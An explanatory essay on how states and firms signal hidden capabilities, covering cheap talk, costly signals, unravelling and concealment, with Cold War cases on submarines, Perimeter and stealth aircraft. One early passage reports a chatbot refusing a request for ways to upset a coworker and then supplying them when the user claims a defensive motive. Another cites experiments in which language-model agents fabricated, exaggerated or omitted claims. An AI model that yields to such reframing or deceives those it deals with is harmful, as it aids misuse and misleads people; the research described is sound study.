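# Signalling hidden capabilities to rivals and governments: credibility, deterrence and miscalculation

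## Why a hidden capability is hard to make others believe

Signalling a hidden capability means trying to convince others that one can do something they cannot observe. The actor may be a state with a secret weapon, or a company with an internal model, meaning an AI model that its developer uses or tests but has not released. The audience is usually a rival or a government whose behaviour the actor wants to change. Scholars of international politics have studied the credibility of such messages since Thomas Schelling's work on threats in the 1960s, mostly with nuclear weapons and crises between states in mind.

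A government that has a secret weapon gains if its rivals believe in the weapon, and so does a government that has none. Both have the same reason to announce one and neither gives up anything by doing so, so a rival learns very little from the announcement. A bluff is a claim to a capability that the claimant lacks or greatly exaggerates, and it can be made in exactly the same words as an honest claim.

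A government that hears a rival boast of a hidden capability has only the rival's words to go on. A chatbot is in the same position when a user states a motive, as Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they posed as someone who expected a coworker to try this on them and wanted to be ready, it described the tactics. Someone who does want to make a coworker unhappy can type the same second request.

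### Private information and the reasons to distort it

People often confuse capability with resolve, which is an actor's willingness to accept losses and risks to get its way. A government that calls up its reserves at great expense shows that it cares about the dispute, but not whether it owns a weapon that no outsider has seen. Another government may own such a weapon but be unwilling to use it. To deter a rival, an actor generally needs the rival to believe it has some capability and some resolve, and evidence for one is often worthless as evidence for the other.

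Both are private information, meaning something one side knows about itself that the other cannot observe directly. The standard account of the consequences comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon argues that because fighting is costly, two governments heading for a clash should both prefer a settlement, and have good reason to tell each other what they know in order to find one. He also cites the economist John Harsanyi's point that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If they disagree, and neither is swayed by patriotism or unable to handle the complexity of the problem, then each must know something that the other does not. Fearon asks why they don't share this information.

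Fearon argues that each side wants a good deal, which gives it reasons to misrepresent what it knows. A government may exaggerate its strength or determination to win concessions or discourage later challenges. It may also hide its strength, because an enemy who knew about it could prepare, or because a successful first strike depends on surprise. And it may hide its determination to avoid looking like the aggressor. A listener therefore can't discount every claim by the same amount, since some governments are stronger than they appear. Fearon considers this combination of private information and incentives to misrepresent it one of only two convincing explanations for how rational governments end up at war.

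His examples show true information failing to get through. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia did fight, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." He had decided in advance to discount a Russian warning. This was a serious mistake but an understandable one, since Russia would have had every reason to issue the same warning even if it meant to give way.

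Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had private information about both sides' capabilities. Their far better intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army, which outsiders had hardly seen in action. Fearon argues that Japan would have accepted a compromise but could not persuade Russia to agree to one. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and a persuasive explanation would have had to include the plan of attack, which would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

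Fearon offers the 1904 case only as a plausible illustration, and writes that the theory of why states hide capabilities had not yet been worked out. The case also depends on a counterfactual, since nobody can know whether the Tsar would have given ground over Korea and Manchuria if he had been told the truth and believed it. But the British, who had recently become Japan's allies, knew much more about the Japanese forces than other Europeans did. This supports the reading because it shows that the information could pass between states whose interests aligned.

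### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Fearon uses a simple model to show why it fails between adversaries. State A is deciding how much to seize from state B, without knowing how strong B is or how much B minds fighting. B can first announce anything it likes. If A seized less after some announcements than after others, B would choose the announcement that led to the smallest seizure, whatever its real condition. A would know this and learn nothing from the choice. Setting aside cases in which A picks the amount at random, A therefore seizes the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed quiet.

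Fearon notes limits to this result in his footnotes. Cheap talk can carry information when the two sides' interests overlap enough, for instance when a negotiator wants to convey that he is serious about reaching terms at all. Parties who meet repeatedly in similar disputes can also build reputations, so that a lie in one dispute hurts them in later ones. Neither exception helps much with a single claim about a new secret weapon. The claimant may have no record of similar claims, and the rival might not find out the truth until the war that both hoped to avoid.

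In principle, an actor can make such a claim credible with a costly signal, which is an act that an actor lacking the claimed quality would not find worth imitating. The encyclopedia entry *Signaling Games* (2007) places the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education among the earliest formal work on the idea. In such a model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is. If able people find study easier, a degree can identify them even when the course taught them nothing useful, because less able people would not think the degree worth the effort. The signal depends on this difference in effort, so employers could not judge ability from a degree that was equally hard for everyone.

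Fearon lists five costly signals that states use to back up their announcements: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home to go back on their word. Most of these show resolve. A prime minister who promises parliament that she will fight makes it harder for herself to back down, but she does not show that she has a working missile. Building weapons bears most directly on capability, but it persuades a rival only if the rival can see the weapons. For a capability that nobody can see, the nearest equivalent is a capability demonstration, a visible use or test meant to show that the capability exists and works.

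Robert Jervis, a political scientist, divided the evidence differently in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of him, describes the distinction as one between signals, which an actor can send easily, and indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely bound up with what the actor is. A government communiqué is a signal, while a seismologist's trace of an underground nuclear test is an index, because a government cannot easily produce the tremor without setting off an explosion of about that size. Jervis also wrote about the manipulation of indices, since a government that learns which traces its rivals are watching has a motive to doctor them.

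Indices have a further weakness, which is that observers need a theory to connect them to what they supposedly reveal. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of social unrest. An official who believes that troubled governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat unrest in a rival country as an index of aggression, and one the rival is unlikely to be staging, but a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Similarly, analysts could agree on how much electricity a company's computers draw but disagree completely about what that implies about its AI capability.

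Yarhi-Milo's historical findings suggest that costly signals do not always persuade their audience. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to examine how American officials judged Soviet intentions under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. Her thesis is that leaders interpret an adversary through their prior beliefs, sometimes ignore costly acts, and give great weight to vivid impressions such as a face-to-face meeting with the other side's leader, while intelligence services rely on the material they specialise in, above all counts of weapons. The cases fitted this thesis better than the rationalist alternatives. The study is about intentions, so applying it to capabilities is an inference. But if it carries over, sending a costly signal does not ensure that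 the audience will take it into account, and a capability with no hardware to count would be especially easy for an intelligence service to underrate.

### A worked example

In an invented example, being believed is worth 10 to anyone, whether or not the claim is true. A demonstration costs 3 for an actor that has the capability. A pretender would have to spend 12 on props and deception to be equally convincing. A bare statement costs nothing.

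| Action | Real holder | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates, and the audience believes | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Only states the claim, and the audience believes | 10 | 10 |
| Does neither, and the audience assumes there is nothing | 0 | 0 |

The holder gains 7 by demonstrating and the pretender would lose 2, so only the holder demonstrates. An audience that understands these payoffs can treat the demonstration as proof. In the row for bare statements, the payoffs of holder and pretender do not differ in this way.

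How much an audience should believe an unsupported claim to a hidden capability depends on how common the capability is and how often actors without it bluff. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, an actor has a 0.3 chance of having the capability, and that all actors with it and half of those without it claim to have it. The probability that an actor has the capability and claims it is then 0.3, and the probability that an actor lacks it but claims it is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance that an actor who makes the claim has the capability is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46.

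The claim has raised the audience's estimate that the actor has the capability from 0.3 to 0.46. That increase will not last unless something restrains the other half of the pretenders. Every real holder speaks up in this example, so the audience knows that a silent actor is a pretender, but it gives one who bluffs a nearly one-half probability of being a holder. The silent pretenders would therefore do better to bluff too. Once they all do, the probability after hearing the claim is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, the same as before the claim. This is a simple case of Fearon's result. A penalty for being caught lying could limit the number of bluffers, but only if somebody can catch them.

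Even the demonstration is less reliable than it looks in the table. It separates holders from pretenders because the value of being believed, 10, lies between the holder's cost of 3 and the pretender's cost of 12. If the stakes rise so that being believed is worth 15, a pretender who fakes the demonstration comes out 3 ahead. If the value stays at 10 but better fakery cuts the pretender's cost to 8, he comes out 2 ahead. In either case, the audience can no longer rely on the demonstration to tell holders from pretenders. A signal that works in a small dispute may therefore fail in a serious one, where its sender most needs it.

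### The unravelling argument, and where it breaks down

By one argument, none of this should matter much when the receiver can check the evidence without trusting the sender, because the truth should come out anyway. Such evidence is called verifiable disclosure. *Signaling Games* defines the pure case as a game in which each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send. The sender then cannot forge a certificate and can only choose whether to show the real one. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) credits the classic analysis to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both published on it in 1981.

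Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and each actor wants the highest rating it can get. Any actor can prove its level without losing anything by doing so. If nobody disclosed, the audience would assume the average, 50. An actor at 80 would be underrated by 30 points, so it discloses, as does every other actor above 50. The audience now knows that silent actors lie between 0 and 50, and assumes 25. Actors above 25 then disclose, which lowers the assumed level to 12.5. This unravelling continues until only an actor at zero has nothing to gain by disclosing. By then the audience takes silence as a sign of weakness, and nearly every actor has disclosed without being forced to.

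If governments behaved like this, a rival's silence about a weapon would be good evidence that no weapon existed. But the argument holds only if actors lose nothing by proving their level, and with secret weapons they usually do lose something. Suppose that any actor who proves its level loses 10 points. The process then stops at 20. Everyone below that stays silent, the audience assumes they average 10, and an actor at exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it discloses or not. If the loss were 50 points, nobody would disclose.

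The loss from proving that a secret weapon exists also varies with the weapon's value. A clandestine capability loses much of its military value once the rival knows enough to counter it, and proof can reveal that much. If proof destroys more than half of a capability's value, unravelling never starts, because the audience begins by assuming a value of 50 and even an actor at 100 would be left with less than 50 after disclosing. Similarly, if a loss of 8 is added to the holder's 3 in the table, the real holder would lose 11 by demonstrating the capability and gain only 10, and so keeps quiet, as the pretender does.

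A state that shows no sign of a capability may also be hiding it out of prudence. In the autumn of 1950 the American government had to decide whether its forces in Korea should cross the 38th parallel into the North, and it looked for signs that China would intervene. *Feigning Weakness*, by Slantchev, reports that it found no significant numbers of Chinese troops south of the Yalu River, no preparations in Beijing for air raids and no economic mobilisation. The Americans concluded that the Chinese warnings were not serious. In late November their Far East Command still estimated that there were no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in Korea, against more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, under orders to hide by day and to stand still if an aircraft passed overhead. Their counter-attack shattered the American-led offensive.

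The Americans had reasoned just as signalling theory recommends. A determined China could have mobilised openly, while a bluffing China would have found that too risky, so they concluded from the lack of open mobilisation that China was probably bluffing. Schelling found the Chinese choice hard to explain, because a conspicuous early entry might have stopped the United Nations forces without a wider war. Slantchev explains it with a model in which a strong actor has two incompatible aims. It wants its opponent to think it strong during bargaining, because that brings a better deal, but if bargaining fails and war comes, it wants the opponent to have thought it weak.

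In the model, one player, who knows whether he is strong or weak, makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the other player rejects it, war follows, and she decides before the fighting whether to pay for extra forces. Those forces are worth the money only against a strong opponent, so she arms only if she thinks the probability that he is strong is above (k − w)/(s − w). Here k is the cost of arming, w is how much her arming would reduce a weak opponent's chance of victory, and s is how much it would reduce a strong opponent's. With illustrative values of 0.15 for k, 0.05 for w and 0.25 for s, she arms if she thinks he is more likely than not to be strong. A strong player wants to keep her belief below that threshold. Slantchev shows that the game has equilibria, which he calls feint equilibria, in which the weak player always makes a modest demand and the strong player sometimes makes a large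 demand and sometimes copies the modest one. When the strong player copies it, he gives up part of what he could have won by bargaining, but he faces an unprepared opponent if war comes.

The model shows that hiding strength in a crisis can be rational, but not that Mao's government reasoned this way, and Slantchev calls his own account of the episode cursory. Other models support the general point. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) also finds that resolved states can imitate unresolved ones to catch the other side unprepared, the reverse of the usual worry that the weak will imitate the strong. He cites similar work by Jeffrey Ritter on alliances, which states sometimes keep secret to prevent countermeasures even though a secret alliance deters nobody.

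Suppose the starting chance that an actor has the weapon is still 0.3, one holder in three stays quiet out of prudence, and no pretender finds it worthwhile to fake a demonstration. An actor is then a silent holder with probability 0.1 and a silent pretender with probability 0.7, so the chance that a silent actor has the weapon is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. Silence still lowers the audience's estimate, but a general cannot ignore a one-in-eight chance of a devastating surprise. If every holder stays quiet, the chance goes back up to 0.3 and the audience learns nothing from silence.

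Finally, some claims cannot be proved. A developer cannot prove that it could build a certain system within six months, because the system does not exist yet, and a government cannot prove that it has nothing left to show. The audience also often cannot tell whether a silent actor is withholding evidence or never had any that it could show. Mahmud and colleagues cite a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye for the general point that when checking is costly or only sometimes possible, silence becomes ambiguous and the unravelling can stall.

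Their own experiments cover this middle ground, where a receiver can check some claims but must take others on trust. In simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales, language-model agents acting as senders chose what to assert, and agents acting as receivers had a limited budget for checking. As the scope for checking changed, the senders shifted between fabricating, exaggerating and leaving things out. The result is only weak direct evidence about governments, because the agents worked in commercial settings under rules that punish a lie once a reliable check exposes it. It does suggest that partial verification changes the form of deception more readily than it removes it. A rival that can count missile silos but can't see inside them should therefore expect truthful claims about the number of silos and doubtful claims about the missiles they hold.

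An actor with a hidden capability, or one that wants others to think it has one, can choose among four policies. It can conceal the capability, which keeps the advantage of surprise but means the capability deters nobody. It can reveal the capability, usually by demonstrating it, and accept that rivals will start working on a counter. It can be deliberately ambiguous, neither confirming nor denying the capability, and hope that rivals will be cautious about what they cannot rule out. Or it can offer proof that outsiders can check without trusting the actor and, if the method is good enough, without learning how the capability works.

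## The case for concealing a capability

Most weapons work better when the enemy does not expect them, but they still work when he does. A new tank, for example, can still fire at an army that knows about it. A clandestine capability, however, depends on a weakness that the rival has not noticed, and it may stop working altogether once the rival finds out. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If the North Koreans understood which flaws in their missiles these techniques exploited, they could repair them.

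Revealing a capability can prompt a rival to counter it, sometimes quickly. If an intelligence agency boasts of having entered a rival's network through an unpatched software flaw, the rival's engineers can look for the flaw and patch it. The agency then loses its access and can no longer threaten to use it. A government that publicly quotes a rival's coded messages runs the same risk, since the rival can change its cipher. A navy that reveals that it can follow a rival's submarines has more time, because the rival must redesign its boats or send them elsewhere, but it can still lose the advantage.

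A government that announces a capability but conceals the method is making a claim that a government without the capability could also make. Proving the claim, however, can reveal other programmes as well. *Dual Use Deception*, a paper on arms control, argues that when technologies are closely tied into a country's armed forces and civilian economy, letting inspectors check one may expose others.

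### Green and Long's theory

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long set out to explain when a state will accept these risks. Long said in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, that scholars had generally expected states to keep such capabilities secret in all circumstances. Green and Long (2020) agree in *Conceal or Reveal?* that secrecy is often right, but argue that long peacetime competition between states can make disclosure worthwhile.

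Long distinguished three settings. In a major war, a state uses the capability because it needs to win. In a crisis, it could reveal the capability to make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Unless the state can make its political gains permanent in the meantime, it has given up the capability for only a short delay. In peacetime competition, it has a better chance of lasting gains because it can influence which forces the rival builds over many years. Long's doubts about disclosure in crises are open to dispute. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three crisis situations that might justify it: when it can replace military action, when it reduces the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, and when it makes up for weakness on the battlefield.

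Green and Long expect a state's peacetime decision to reveal or conceal a capability to depend largely on how unique the capability is (whether the state has other ways of doing the same job) and on how well and how quickly the rival could respond. A state should be most willing to reveal a capability that it could replace and that the rival would struggle to counter. It should keep secret one that it could not replace and that the rival could easily defeat. Long called the other two combinations more mixed, and did not claim that only these two variables mattered.

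Suppose the chance of war is 0.1 and a state's hidden capability would be worth 100 in a war. The expected loss from revealing it is then 0.1 × 100 × r × u, where r is the chance that the rival counters it in time and u is the share of the capability's value that the state could not replace by other means.

| | Responsive rival (r = 0.8) | Slow rival (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique capability (u = 0.8) | 6.4 | 2.4 |
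| One of several (u = 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.6 |

If disclosure brings political gains worth 2, the state should conceal a unique capability from either kind of rival and reveal one that it can replace. If the gains are worth 3, it should conceal a capability only if it is unique and the rival is responsive. A higher chance of war makes concealment more attractive in every case in the table. If that chance is 0.3, every loss triples, and with gains of 3 the state should reveal a capability only if it is replaceable and the rival is slow.

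Green and Long's historical examples fall in opposite corners of such a table. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The programme had great potential value in war, and the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it exploited quite easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to expose Soviet lies about the shooting down of Korean Airlines Flight 007. The United States had other ways to listen, and Green and Long expected the Soviet air defence forces to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures and encryption. The evidence for CANOPY WING is thin because it comes from a rival's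 spies, and Green and Long say only that their two variables may explain the decision to reveal the 1983 intercepts.

They also describe how a state can soften the trade-off, at least for a time, by letting a rival see what a capability does while deceiving the rival about how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. American officials knew from a French intelligence coup which Western technologies the KGB was trying to obtain, and they reportedly fed the Soviets misleading details. In 1988 the CIA assessed that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but it found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. This does not establish that the deception was the reason, because stealth might have been hard to counter even with accurate information.

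### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main test of the theory is the American effort to find Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. These submarines were meant to be a second-strike force that would survive a first strike by staying hidden. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, another of their articles, argues that the United States was much more successful at finding them than most analysts have recognised.

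The Americans combined several sources to track Soviet missile submarines. *U.S. Submarines Keep Vigilant Watch on Soviet Strategic Missile Submarines* describes how, from the early 1960s, reconnaissance satellites could spot submarines preparing for sea. This alerted the operators of SOSUS, a network of listening devices on the seabed, who followed the submarines past Norway and through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American attack submarines then tried to trail them on patrol. In March 1978, according to the Submarine Force Museum, the USS *Batfish*, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Satellites and Norwegian intelligence had indicated that the submarine would probably sail. A report on the operation later became public, but only in heavily censored form.

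Long told International Security that in the 1960s both variables favoured secrecy. Tracking Soviet submarines gave the United States warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, which it could hardly get any other way. American officials also thought the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily if they understood it, for instance by making their submarines quieter. The theory predicts concealment under these conditions, and the United States did conceal the capability.

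The Soviets found out anyway, from a spy ring led by John Walker in the US Navy. Long says that they then changed their submarine programme radically. Instead of sending missile submarines close to the American coast, they built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines near the Soviet Union, where other forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Robert Toth reported the link to the spy ring in the *Los Angeles Times* on 17 June 1985.

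This leak is valuable evidence because historians can seldom see what a rival would have done if it had learned a secret. It supports the American fear of a Soviet response, but according to Long, the Soviets mainly moved their submarines rather than quietening them. A government that considers only the most obvious countermeasure can therefore underestimate a rival's ability to respond. The leak may also not fully explain the retreat to home waters, which Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, attributes to better Western methods of hunting submarines, longer-range missiles, and a longstanding Soviet preference for defence.

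In the 1980s the Americans became much more open about the capability, and senior admirals described it in public, including in testimony to Congress. Long explains that the United States had regained some of the capability and no longer expected the Soviets to counter it easily, because Soviet shipyards struggled to build truly quiet submarines. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim had been to show the Soviets a mountain of American industrial and military strength that was too high to climb. This disclosure again matched the theory's prediction.

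Other evidence complicates the contrast between a secretive period and an open one. In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, Perse (1986) surveyed congressional hearings, defence secretaries' annual reports and other official statements from 1970 to 1985, and found that they implied throughout that the United States would attack Soviet missile submarines in a war. The Carter administration denied any such intention, but Perse thought the Soviets probably found the denials implausible given everything else officials were saying. When Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, openly declared the intention in January 1986, he was only making explicit what the Soviets already had good reason to believe.

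Most of these statements were about what the navy intended to do, whereas Green and Long's theory is about what it was able to do. Soviet leaders could have been certain that the Americans wanted to sink their submarines and still have underestimated how often the US Navy could find them. Perse's material gives the theory some support, since it includes Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro's statement in early 1982 that Soviet submarines were easier to detect and destroy when they came out into the Atlantic or Pacific. But the later openness may not have changed much. According to the study's covering memorandum, the Soviets had probably been taking whatever countermeasures they could for at least fifteen years, and further American declarations were unlikely to alter their plans much.

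Both of the theory's main predictions therefore held in this case. The case is a better test of responsiveness than of uniqueness, because Long explains the change in the 1980s by the Soviets' difficulty in responding and says little about whether the United States had acquired substitutes. It also covers only one country and one technology. It is less certain that disclosure worked than that it happened, since Long judges it "fairly effective" but its effects are hard to separate from the other strains on the Soviet Union in its last decade.

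Rivals can also get better at responding. McHugh describes a standing US Navy programme to study how an enemy might detect US missile submarines and to develop countermeasures where necessary. If a state reveals a new way of finding submarines to a navy with such a programme, it can expect a faster response than the Soviets managed. Stefanick (2025) argues that protection for missile submarines will probably improve faster than the means of attacking them, and expects the submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

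### Third parties

Green and Long's two variables concern only the state with the capability and its main rival. Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, object that revealing a capability can also spread the technology to third parties. Even if a disclosure looks safe because the rival is slow, a more capable third state could copy the technology and use it against the first state or its allies. In the invented table, this risk applies to every combination, including the one where disclosure looks easiest to justify.

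The submarine case suggests an answer to Allison and Herzog's objection for some technologies. When American admirals told Congress that they could find Soviet submarines, they did not give any third country the satellites, seabed arrays and nuclear-powered attack submarines it would have needed to do the same. The industrial strength that discouraged the Soviets would have discouraged most imitators too. The answer is much weaker for a capability that is mainly an idea or a piece of code, which a competent team might reproduce once it knew where to look. Long expects cyberspace to offer growing opportunities for clandestine capabilities, so the objection could become more important.

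### Feigned weakness and the risk of war

Some states have a reason to hide their strength even if a rival could not neutralise it. In Slantchev's feint equilibria, the strong player copies the weak player's modest demand with probability (1 − p)q/[p(1 − q)], where p is the opponent's initial belief that the player is strong and q is the belief above which the opponent arms. With the values used earlier for this model, q is 0.5, so if p is 0.6, the strong player feigns weakness two times in three.

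The strong player feigns weakness more often if arming becomes more expensive for the opponent, because she then needs stronger evidence of danger before she arms. If her cost of arming goes up from 0.15 to 0.16, q rises to 0.55 and he feigns weakness about four times in five. More surprisingly, he does so less often when he has more to gain by it. If her extra forces would cut a strong player's chance of victory by 0.35 instead of 0.25, q and the probability of a feint both fall to one third. Because a surprise would hurt her more, she arms on a slighter suspicion, and he has to lower his demand further to avoid alarming her.

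Slantchev also develops a version in which both players choose how hard to fight, and his formulas show how concealment can make a settlement harder to reach. Suppose a strong player can fight as easily as his opponent, while a weak one would find fighting so hard that he would give up. If the opponent knows he is facing a strong player, each has a one-half chance of winning. After subtracting the losses from fighting, each expects to end up with a quarter of the prize's value. Fighting would waste the other half, so there are many ways to divide the prize that both would prefer to war.

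Now suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be strong or weak. She puts in less effort, which raises his chance of winning to two thirds. But she also estimates her own chance at two thirds, because she might be facing a weak player who would give up. After costs, he expects four ninths of the prize and she expects five ninths. These shares add up to the whole prize, so no division can give both players more than they expect from fighting.

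The strong side may also misread its opponent's confidence. A state that sees a rival take great risks might normally wonder whether the rival is stronger than it looks. But if it has spent months persuading the rival to be confident, it will attribute the boldness to its own deception. Slantchev argues that war may then be the only way to correct both sides' estimates.

Feigning weakness does not make war more likely in every version of the model. If the opponent always accepts the modest demand, a strong player who makes it gets a worse deal but avoids war. Strong players who make the large demand also face a lower risk of war than they would if all strong players had to prove their strength. The danger of war is greatest when the strong player would rather fight even a prepared opponent than settle for the modest terms. He then makes the modest demand hoping that she will reject it and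 fight unprepared. It is hard to know how often governments have been in that position, because a government that lured a rival into war would have good reason to deny it.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a capability harder for its owner to use. Green and Long describe American special access programmes, which restrict knowledge of a project to a short list of people. Even in classified war games, many players are not on the list, and the organisers ask them to trust that some unexplained capability exists and will work. One participant called this "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about a capability cannot plan properly around it, and very few officials know enough about all the secret programmes to judge which should stay secret. Holmes adds that a weapon may work badly, or not at all, if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. These problems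 are part of the reason for selective disclosure, the policy of choosing what to reveal for strategic effect, which Mahnken recommends in *Selective Disclosure*.

The main drawback of concealment is that a capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Green and Long use Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* as an example. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. The Soviets have not told anyone, so the machine does nothing to stop a rogue American general from ordering an attack. They could have announced the machine without making it less destructive, but revealing a clandestine capability often makes it less effective. A summary of Green and Long's work from the Center for Global Security Research (2016) warns that failures of deterrence may be inevitable if such capabilities stay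 hidden.

In the 1960s, the United States kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. If war had come, the US Navy might have sunk many of them at sea. But as long as Soviet leaders thought the submarines were safe, the American ability to find them gave Moscow no reason to be more cautious in a crisis.

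## The case for revealing a capability

The Soviet Union also kept secret a system that could deter the Americans only if they knew about it. Perimeter, which Western journalists nicknamed the Dead Hand, was designed to order nuclear retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders or cut them off from their forces. It is the nearest real equivalent of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Perimeter entered service in 1986, according to the Russian defence ministry's website, as cited in Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019).

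*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains how Perimeter fitted into Soviet procedures. In peacetime, Soviet launch systems physically could not carry out a launch order. If the leaders received warning of an attack, they could send a preliminary command that connected the systems without launching anything. This command also gave a reserve command post the authority to order a launch, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter's command missiles could then take off and transmit the order to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

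It is still unclear how much the officers at the reserve post could decide for themselves. According to Soviet documents, Perimeter never worked as it does in the popular story, where a machine gives the order as soon as it detects the right conditions, perhaps with no human involved. Podvig writes that Soviet officials did discuss such a mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on in a period of high tension and told the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership, but the idea did not win enough support at the top. Ryabikhin treats most other details as rumour, including a claim that Perimeter relies on artificial intelligence software.

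The Soviet government kept quiet even about Perimeter, the version it did build. More than twenty years after the system entered service, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) described a magazine article as "a public unveiling" of it. In 2011 General Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was still on duty.

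An announcement in the 1980s could have warned an American president that killing the Soviet leaders would not prevent retaliation. But the Americans would have had only Moscow's word for it. Podvig doubts that they would have believed a Soviet explanation of these procedures, since the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first had met considerable scepticism. In the film, an American general dismisses news of the doomsday machine as "an obvious commie trick". An announcement would also have given the Americans a reason to hunt for the reserve command post and the command missiles. No American attack came, so the secrecy did no known harm, though the Soviet Union lost whatever extra caution a credible announcement would have produced in Washington.

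### Why strength is hard to judge from outside

In *Signals of strength*, Montgomery (2019) argues that military strength is hard to gauge, so a state that wants to deter an enemy or reassure an ally may have to demonstrate a capability before either will believe in it. Montgomery argues that scholars have paid too little attention to such demonstrations. They have usually assumed that states disguise or play down their capabilities, or that states show off weapons for prestige or to communicate their interests and resolve.

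Sometimes even a weapon's owner does not know how well it will work. Lewis (1989), in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, recalls that before the Second World War many people expected bombers to force a country into submission even against organised defences. Nobody ran realistic tests, and the early bombing campaigns disappointed both sides. An outsider who had counted the bombers correctly would still have misjudged what they could do.

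Counting can also mislead when a capability depends on several systems working together. Lewis cites the Israeli air force's victory over Syria in the Bekaa Valley in 1982. The Syrians knew that the Israelis had a good air force, but Israeli pilots also relied on early-warning systems, electronic countermeasures and drones. None of these would have looked decisive on its own to a Syrian analyst.

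A demonstration can settle some of these doubts. Mahnken describes an American operation that showed a B-52 bomber could sink an amphibious ship, and a 2018 exercise in which the US Army fired an anti-ship missile from the back of a truck at a decommissioned landing ship. An observer who had thought these things impossible would have had to reconsider, but would not have learned how many such missiles the army had or how well the crew would perform under fire. Iran has built a mock-up of an American aircraft carrier and attacked it, but the mock-up has no defences, so the attack is weaker evidence of what Iran could do to a real carrier.

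Demonstrations can also fail in public. Lewis describes GIANT PATRIOT, an American programme in which the air force test-launched four Minuteman missiles from operational silos, with only enough fuel for a short flight. The results were unimpressive. Officials later said they had fixed the problems, but they held no further tests of this kind, largely because they feared the signal that more failures would send. A state may therefore avoid demonstrating a weapon that probably works.

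### American disclosures and the Soviet response

In Mahnken's account, a state can reveal a capability to deter a rival or to make the rival spend money countering it, preferably more than the capability cost. He contrasts this selective disclosure with a standard weapons programme, which is public from the start, and with a classified programme, which a government hides for as long as secrecy is useful. To compare programmes, he records when each one began, when the government unveiled it, when it entered service, when it first saw combat, and when an adversary learned in detail how it worked.

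His main cases are American programmes from the last decades of the Cold War. He presents the B-1 bomber as a standard programme, and the F-117 and B-2 as classified ones. Both are stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect. Only the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of missile defence tests, fits his definition of selective disclosure.

| Programme | What the United States showed | What it held back | Soviet response in Mahnken's account |
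|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 | The programme itself, from the beginning | Some technical details | A similar-looking bomber, the Tu-160; continued heavy spending on air defence |
| F-117 | Work on stealth in August 1980; the aircraft in November 1988 | An operational aircraft, from October 1983 | Air defence budget up 8% a year after deployment |
| B-2 | Overall cost in June 1986; the aircraft in November 1988 | Its detailed capabilities | No separate response |
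| Homing Overlay Experiment | Four tests in 1983 and 1984, the last a hit | A plan to fake a hit, and help given to the interceptor | Alarm among leaders about American missile defence |

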